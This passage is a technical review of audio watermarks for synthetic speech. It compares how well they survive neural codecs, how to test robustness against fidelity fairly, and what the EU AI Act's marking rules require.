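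Voice similarity scores need checking too. Wen and colleagues report cosine similarities of 1.10 and 1.13 for two text-to-speech systems, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so at least those two scores must be wrong.

### The argument that codecs will win

Özer and colleagues suspect that watermarks fail under neural codecs for a more fundamental reason than poor training: watermarks need the same inaudible details that codecs discard, so a perfect codec would remove the mark. Codecs also usually come last in the processing chain, so they determine what remains in the audio.

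Suppose an ideal codec gives the same output for any two recordings that listeners cannot tell apart. It would turn an unmarked clip and its imperceptibly marked version into the same file, so no detector could distinguish them. Imperceptibly marked versions of the clip with different payloads would also become identical, so the capacity would be zero.

But a codec can sound perfect without meeting that assumption. It only has to preserve what people hear, and may keep some inaudible detail because removing it would save little space. Real codecs also introduce audible errors, so they fall far short of the ideal in other ways. The argument also does not cover a generator that encodes a message by choosing between two equally natural readings. Neither reading sounds marked, but listeners can hear the difference between them, so an ideal codec would have to preserve it.

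Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) agree in *LATENT-MARK* that codecs discard faint, noise-like watermarks, but propose putting the mark in features that codecs keep. A neural codec's encoder turns each short frame of audio into a list of numbers, called a latent representation. Their software adjusts the waveform until these lists lean, on average, in a secret direction. To detect this zero-bit mark, the detector encodes a suspect clip and checks whether its lists lean that way more than those of clean audio do. To avoid depending on one codec, the software optimises the same waveform for several at once, and Chen and colleagues report that the mark also survives codecs not used in the optimisation.

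Brulec and colleagues measured directly whether codecs preserve some directions better than others. DeltaMark adds a pattern that depends only on the payload to EnCodec's latent representation. After decoding the speech and passing it through EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, they measured how much of the pattern remained in its original direction. On average, 46 per cent remained for DeltaMark's learned patterns and 24 per cent for random patterns of the same size. At 6 kilobits per second, the figures were 38 and 16 per cent.

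The advantage depended mostly on which of the 128 latent channels carried the pattern. Shuffling the channels reduced the preserved share to 25 per cent at the higher bit rate, while shuffling the pattern in time only reduced it to 42 per cent. A version of DeltaMark trained without codec attacks still delivered 63.1 per cent of messages after EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, compared with 84.0 per cent for the standard version. EnCodec therefore keeps some changes that carry a message, as Chen and colleagues' argument requires, but these results do not show whether those changes are inaudible.

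### What codec-aware watermarks give up

DeltaMark's PESQ against the original is 3.32, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal. EnCodec causes much of this loss, since its unmarked reconstruction scores only 3.89 even without the compression step. The marked speech scores 3.73 against that reconstruction, so the watermark itself still makes a considerable difference. No listening test was done, so DeltaMark may survive codecs partly because its watermark is audible.

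Wu and colleagues show the same trade-off within one system, NeuMark, which adds its payload to the latent representation of SpeechTokenizer. They trained one version to match SpeechTokenizer's own reconstruction of the speech and another to match the original recording. After EnCodec compression at 6 kilobits per second, the second version decoded 98 per cent of bits, against 93 per cent for the first. But its PESQ against the unmarked reconstruction was only 3.35, compared with 4.36 for the first. Both versions scored 2.5 or less against the original recording.

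In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, the attack settings during training made the difference. The watermark carries 32 bits, and PESQ is for marked speech before any attack:

| Training | PESQ | Bit accuracy after EnCodec at 24 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced over many attacks | 3.73 | 78.8% |
| EnCodec attacks only at 24 kHz | 3.51 | 95.6% |
| Same, with EnCodec attacks more often | 3.43 | 97.1% |

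If errors were independent, 97.1 per cent bit accuracy would leave only 39 per cent of 32-bit messages intact. The last version was trained to survive EnCodec, but adding its watermark lowers PESQ more than EnCodec does. Watermarked speech scores 3.43 before any attack, while unmarked speech scores 3.63 after EnCodec.

The watermark signal itself causes little of that damage. Switching it off raised PESQ by less than 0.01 in the balanced version and lowered it in the second version. Most of the loss must therefore come from the network that rebuilds the speech, including how training for robustness changed it. A better network might reduce the loss, but the only replacement tried lowered both PESQ and bit accuracy.

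### Training on one codec and testing on another

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* gives the best evidence that a watermark can survive codecs with little loss of quality. Its authors used Descript Audio Codec to generate the marked speech and trained otherwise identical watermarks against different codecs. The watermarks carry no payload. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so a useless detector would score about 1:

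| Attack | Trained on EnCodec | Trained on Mimi | Trained on SNAC | Trained on both Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 99.7% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.9% | 62.7% |
| Descript Audio Codec | 6.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Mimi | 1.1% | 96.7% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| SNAC | 0.9% | 2.3% | 96.8% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
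| NanoCodec | 1.9% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 77.2% | 0.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 28.1% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 2.2% |
| Reverberation | 3.0% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Training on EnCodec hardly helped against any other codec, and even without an attack the detector found only 21 per cent of the watermarks. Training on Mimi or SNAC worked far better. These codecs use only about 1 kilobit per second, and the authors suggest that such heavy compression forces the watermark into more essential parts of the speech. But a low bit rate alone doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive other codecs, because the one trained on Mimi failed almost completely after SNAC.

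The version trained on both codecs sounded close to the original. In a comparative MOS test against natural recordings, 26 listeners gave it an average of −0.09, with a margin of 0.30. Its PESQ was 4.39, which is 0.04 below that of the same speech generator without a watermark. This is a counterexample to the idea that today's codecs must remove any high-fidelity watermark. The feature-aligned watermark is also evidence against this idea, because listeners found its larger changes about as hard to detect as AudioSeal's.

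Neither result refutes the argument about an ideal codec, which does not exist. The listening test is also too small to show that nobody could hear the mark, and each codec-aware system has at least one codec that causes trouble:

| Watermark | Payload | A codec absent from training that it survived | A codec or setting that weakened or defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaMark | 16 bits | Descript Audio Codec: 97–99% detected, 57–76% of messages intact | TiCodec: 7% detected, no messages intact |
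| NeuMark, trained on the original | 16 bits | Descript Audio Codec: nearly 100% of bits correct | WavTokenizer: 54% of bits correct |
| Codec-internal watermark | 32 bits | None reported | EnCodec at 16 kHz: bit accuracy near chance |
| Trained on Mimi and SNAC | None | NanoCodec: 77% detected | SpeechTokenizer: 63% detected |

WavTokenizer represents speech with a single codebook, which leaves little room for extra information. As codecs become more efficient, results for older ones such as EnCodec will be less useful for predicting whether a watermark survives. Developers should keep at least one recent codec out of both training and design decisions. In the cross-codec study, the combination of Mimi and SNAC was chosen after initial results were known, so success on the codecs used in those experiments is slightly weaker evidence than success on a new one.

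A clip may also pass through several codecs as people share it. The watermark trained on Mimi and SNAC had a detection rate of 50.9 per cent after two randomly chosen neural codecs and 21.9 per cent after three. The tests did not include neural vocoders or noise-removal networks, so the watermark's robustness to those is unknown.

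## Comparing systems on all three quantities

Most codec-aware watermarks have lower PESQ scores than AudioSeal, so comparing them with AudioSeal on robustness alone is unfair to AudioSeal. Most published tables have the same problem because they show each system only at the watermark strength its developers chose. If one system sounds better and another survives more attacks, the table can't show which design is better, because either system could trade some sound quality for robustness, or some robustness for sound quality.

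If system A has higher fidelity and robustness than system B at the same payload and false-positive rate, B cannot match A by changing watermark strength alone, because making B's watermark quieter to match A's fidelity would normally make it even less robust. This shows only that A is better at A's level of fidelity, and the order could differ at another level.

### An invented comparison

Suppose systems A and B each write 16 bits into a three-second clip, and both detectors flag 1 per cent of unmarked clips. At the recommended settings, A has a PESQ of 4.50 and delivers 62 per cent of its messages intact after a harsh MP3 export. B has a PESQ of 4.26 and delivers 84 per cent. B looks like the more robust design. A tester then multiplies each watermark's amplitude by several constants and repeats the test:

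| System | Amplitude | SNR | PESQ | Messages intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended | 34.0 dB | 4.50 | 62% |
| A | × 1.5 | 30.5 dB | 4.40 | 79% |
| A | × 2 | 28.0 dB | 4.27 | 91% |
| B | × 0.5 | 36.0 dB | 4.49 | 44% |
| B | × 0.67 | 33.5 dB | 4.39 | 66% |
| B | Recommended | 30.0 dB | 4.26 | 84% |

At a PESQ of about 4.26, A now delivers 91 per cent of its messages and B delivers 84 per cent. A also delivers a higher percentage than B near 4.39 and 4.50. B had looked more robust only because its developers recommended a louder setting.

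Which system does better still depends on the fidelity measure. At an SNR of about 30 dB, B delivers 84 per cent and A 79 per cent. A can use more power than B at the same PESQ, perhaps because it places the watermark where speech masks it. If PESQ overestimates that masking, A's advantage may disappear. The tester should therefore have listeners compare the two systems at the matched settings.

The comparison also needs enough clips to distinguish the systems. With 300 clips per system, the seven-point gap between 91 and 84 per cent has a margin of error of about five points, if the two sets of results are independent. Detecting a smaller gap reliably would take more clips.

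Testing at a second payload could change the ranking again. At 32 bits per clip and the same PESQ, A might deliver 58 per cent of its messages and B 70 per cent. A would then be the better choice for short messages and B for long ones.

### How to match the conditions

The tester should fix the clip length and the number of message bits, then set each detector's threshold so that all the detectors have the same false-positive rate. The tester should then vary the watermark strength and plot robustness against fidelity, with a separate curve for each attack, because an average over attacks can hide a complete failure under one of them.

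Systems have to be compared at the same false-positive rate after the attack as well as before it. Zhu and colleagues set AudioSeal's threshold to flag 1 per cent of clean, unmarked clips. After the clips passed through EnCodec, AudioSeal detected 85 per cent of marked clips but also flagged 58 per cent of unmarked ones. When they reset the threshold to flag 1 per cent of unmarked clips after EnCodec, detection fell to 9 per cent.

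A tester can vary the strength of a post-hoc watermark without a built-in control by subtracting the host from the marked clip, multiplying the difference by a constant and adding it back to the host. This gives the trade-off curve for the finished system, whose detector learned to read marks at one strength. Retraining the system at each strength shows what the design can do, but takes more computing. This may be practical for a small model. One full training run of KeyBound, for example, took about 1.6 hours on a single graphics card.

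An in-generation watermark often has no unwatermarked host audio to subtract, so the tester has to change a setting that controls the mark's strength, such as the weight on sound quality during training, and generate new clips.

Every system should be tested on the same clips with the same software. AudioSeal's PESQ was 3.44 on one-second clips in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but 4.43 on clips of about five seconds in *AWARE* (Pavlović, Stanarević and colleagues, 2025). Without any attack on the audio, its decoder got 91 per cent of bits right in the first study and all of them in the second. A plot combining the two papers' results would mostly show the difference between their tests.

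### SilentCipher before and after retraining

Özer and colleagues retrained SilentCipher on their harsher attacks and let its watermark get louder. Its SI-SNR fell from 49.1 to 31.8 dB, so the change to the audio had about 54 times as much power. Mean bit accuracy on speech under those attacks rose from 81 to 92 per cent.

These two operating points don't lie on one trade-off curve, because the attacks used in training, the limit on the watermark's strength and the training data all changed between them. Separating the effects would have required one version trained on the new attacks with the old strength limit and another trained on the old attacks with the new limit, both using the same data.

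After retraining, message accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 29 to 96 per cent, averaged over speech, music and environmental sound. The noise was 20 to 40 dB below the audio. The original watermark, at about 49 dB below the audio, was always much weaker than the noise, while the retrained one was sometimes stronger. This extra power probably explains much of the improvement. Under the harsher time stretching, however, message accuracy stayed at zero despite the extra power and the retraining.

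### AWARE and its perceptual budget

AWARE has no trained embedder, and its detector is a network with fixed random weights. For each clip, the software adjusts the spectrogram's magnitudes, only between 1 and 4 kHz, in 500 small steps until the detector reads the intended message. It keeps the original phase.

A *perceptual budget* limits each change in proportion to the sound already there. If M is the magnitude of one frequency in one frame, the largest allowed change is

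M · 10^(−τ/20)

where τ is the budget in decibels. A higher τ means a quieter watermark. Pavlović and colleagues varied τ and plotted bit errors against PESQ for a range of attacks. They chose 6.2 dB, which lets each magnitude change by up to 49 per cent and gives a PESQ of 4.26. Doubling τ to 12.4 dB would reduce the limit to 24 per cent. The paper gives exact results only for the chosen budget.

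It also compares that setting with one setting each for WavMark and AudioSeal. The lower rows show the share of bits each decoder got wrong:

| Measure or attack | WavMark | AudioSeal | AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 4.23 | 4.43 | 4.26 |
| Gaussian noise, 20 dB | 46.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| BigVGAN vocoder | 50.0% | 39.0% | 1.6% |
| EnCodec | 50.0% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Half the clip removed | 3.7% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
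| Simulated internet call | 23.9% | 48.0% | 10.2% |

AWARE and WavMark have nearly the same PESQ, so this is close to a matched comparison. AWARE makes far fewer errors under four of the five attacks, but WavMark makes fewer when half the clip is missing.

AudioSeal's PESQ is 0.17 higher than AWARE's, so making its watermark louder might let it overtake AWARE under noise, where it trails by only about two percentage points. AudioSeal would have to improve much more to catch up after BigVGAN. Under EnCodec and with half the clip removed, AudioSeal already has fewer errors than AWARE as well as the higher PESQ.

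Pavlović and colleagues say that they matched the payload at 16 bits per second, but the main version of AWARE appears to spread one message over the whole clip, which would be only about 3 bits per second. They also tested a version that writes a 20-bit message into every second of audio. Its PESQ was almost unchanged at 4.24, and its bit error rate was often similar. The main difference was that it missed more watermarks, which a plot of bit errors alone would not show. When the researchers simulated playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again, this version had a bit error rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the main version, but it missed 58 per cent of watermarks, compared with 11 per cent.

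### KeyBound at different strengths

Zhu and colleagues retrained KeyBound with several limits on SNR, for 30,000 steps each time. They then passed the marked speech through a noise-removal program. Bit accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent for the loudest watermark to 79.2 per cent for the quietest, while PESQ rose. The version they chose has a PESQ of 3.03 and a bit accuracy of 98 per cent in this test.

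The loss is larger when measured in whole messages. If errors were independent, about 97 per cent of 16-bit messages would be intact at the loud end and only about 2 per cent at the quiet end. Errors often cluster, so the true figure at the quiet end may be higher. Detection declined much less than bit accuracy, so a quiet setting might be enough to label speech as synthetic but not to trace a customer.

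Zhu and colleagues also varied the payload. KeyBound read 8-bit and 16-bit messages almost perfectly, but bit accuracy dropped to 72 per cent at 32 bits and 64 per cent at 64 bits, even with more training. If the errors were independent, the 32-bit version would carry about 4.6 bits of information and the 64-bit version about 3.7. Even if the decoder read some positions perfectly and guessed the others, the two versions would carry only about 14 and 18 bits.

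This is unlikely to be a hard limit on capacity. A 64-bit network could have written each of 16 message bits four times, so it should be able to carry at least as much information as the 16-bit version. Training probably failed to find a good code for the longer messages. A poor result at a higher payload can therefore come from the training method as well as from the trade-off.

### Whether better design can move the curve

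Theory limits how much data any watermark can carry at a given fidelity and level of damage. Existing systems operate far below that limit, so they have room to improve fidelity, capacity or robustness without sacrificing another of the three.

Retraining improved both the fidelity and the robustness of AudioSeal. Its SI-SNR, MCD and ViSQOL scores all improved slightly, and its watermark, unlike SilentCipher's, did not get louder. Its message accuracy under the harsher attacks rose from 72 to 80 per cent on speech and from 68 to 81 per cent on music. The new version must therefore lie above the old trade-off curve on this test.

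The cause of the improvement is less certain, because Özer and colleagues tested AudioSeal on the same kinds of attack they had used to retrain it, and they also added a large amount of music to its training data. The improvement might be smaller for other attacks or recordings.

AWARE gives more direct evidence about design, because Pavlović and colleagues replaced parts of the detector while keeping the perceptual budget fixed. The standard version has two filters for each message bit, one to detect a 0 and the other to detect a 1. It averages each filter's output over the clip and picks the bit value with the larger average. Because the average ignores order, swapping two parts of the clip caused no errors. With a conventional output layer, the error rate after the same swap was 38.6 per cent.

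In another test, removing the part of the detector that groups frequencies along the mel scale raised the error rate after BigVGAN from 1.6 to 53 per cent. BigVGAN rebuilds speech from a mel-spectrogram, so a detector that uses the same representation can find information that BigVGAN preserves.

A fixed budget doesn't guarantee equal fidelity, because the software may use more of it in one version than in another. The paper gives no PESQ scores for the altered versions. Still, the large differences under the same budget suggest that the detector's design matters a great deal.

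KeyBound is a less conclusive example. Training with EnCodec raised bit accuracy after EnCodec compression from 54 to 98 per cent but lowered PESQ from 3.45 to 3.03. The network trained without EnCodec made a quieter watermark, so some of the gain in robustness may come from loudness. The two versions need to be compared at equal PESQ.

Like Özer and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues think the conflict is structural, because codecs discard the masked details that hold an imperceptible watermark. This explains why the trade-off keeps appearing, but it does not determine how much fidelity a watermark must lose to be robust. For example, the cross-codec watermark trained on Mimi and SNAC survived several codecs with almost no loss of PESQ.

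To prove that a new design is better over a range, a developer should show that its curve lies above the old one throughout that range by more than the margin of error. The test should include attacks and a fidelity measure that were not used to train either system. Listeners should then compare the systems at several matched settings. If the curves cross, the new design is better only for some uses.

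### What European law requires

A provider that sells synthetic speech in the European Union also has a legal reason to measure robustness. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Union's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the methods they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, though providers may consider the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

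The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives systems placed on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines reliability as accurate identification under normal conditions, and robustness as accurate identification under varying conditions, including common alterations and adversarial attacks. The guidelines set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate, and they do not require providers to use technology that is still experimental.

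Adversarial attacks can be much harder for a watermark to survive than common edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to turn KeyBound's marked speech back into unmarked speech, without access to the detector or the secret key. After 20,000 training steps, the network had reduced detection to 2 per cent. It also raised PESQ from about 3.0 to 4.4, so removing the watermark made the speech closer to the original. A curve based only on codecs and noise would not have shown this weakness.

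Providers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dated 10 June 2026, to demonstrate compliance, although signing it is not conclusive proof. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of that month.

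The EU's code of practice generally calls for audio to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Neither DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) nor the summary by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, mentions a numerical level for robustness or fidelity. The code therefore appears to let providers choose the operating point.

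The law does not require a long payload. The marking has to show that the audio is artificial, and under the Commission's guidelines it should not process information about the creator. A provider that wants to trace customers has to justify the payload for that separately. Interoperability may still require a few bits. By 2 February 2027, signatories must help the public find the right detector, and IPTC reports that one permitted method is a publicly readable signpost in the content. If the watermark carried that signpost, identifying one of 1,000 detectors would take 10 bits.

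### A checklist for published tables

DLA Piper advises companies buying generative tools to ask whether the markings survive ordinary processing, and to ask for an answer they can test. The table lists what to check in the results a supplier or researcher provides, with AWARE and KeyBound as examples:

| Item | What to check | AWARE | KeyBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric version | The exact version of PESQ, MCD or ViSQOL | PESQ version not stated | Wideband PESQ |
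| Reference | Host, unmarked generator output or natural recording | Not stated, presumably the host | Host |
| Clip length | Long enough for the metric, and equal for all systems | About 5 seconds | 1 second, but 1.1 for WavMark |
| Sample rate | High enough to include the whole watermark | 16 kHz | 16 kHz, but 22.05 kHz for Timbre |
| Payload | Message bits per clip and per second | Stated as 16 bits per second, possibly 16 per clip | 16 bits per second, but 10 for Timbre |
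| False-positive rate | Equal for all systems, including after attacks | Below 1% on clean audio, and listed for each attack | 1% on clean audio, with a separate check after attacks |
| Attack strengths | Noise levels, bit rates and codec versions | Mostly given, but no bit rate for EnCodec | Given |
| Worst clips | A low percentile or results for each clip | Average and standard deviation of PESQ | Average PESQ only |
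| Training target | Any metric used to train the system or choose its settings | PESQ helped to choose the budget | Training included an SNR limit |

A gap in the table matters most when it could reverse the result. KeyBound's one-second clips are too short for PESQ, so its score of 3.03 is a poor guide to how its watermark would sound in a full sentence. AWARE's 17.9 per cent error rate is hard to compare with results from other papers because the EnCodec bit rate is missing. A buyer could resolve both problems by asking the developers to rerun the tests on clips of at least five seconds, with EnCodec at several stated bit rates.
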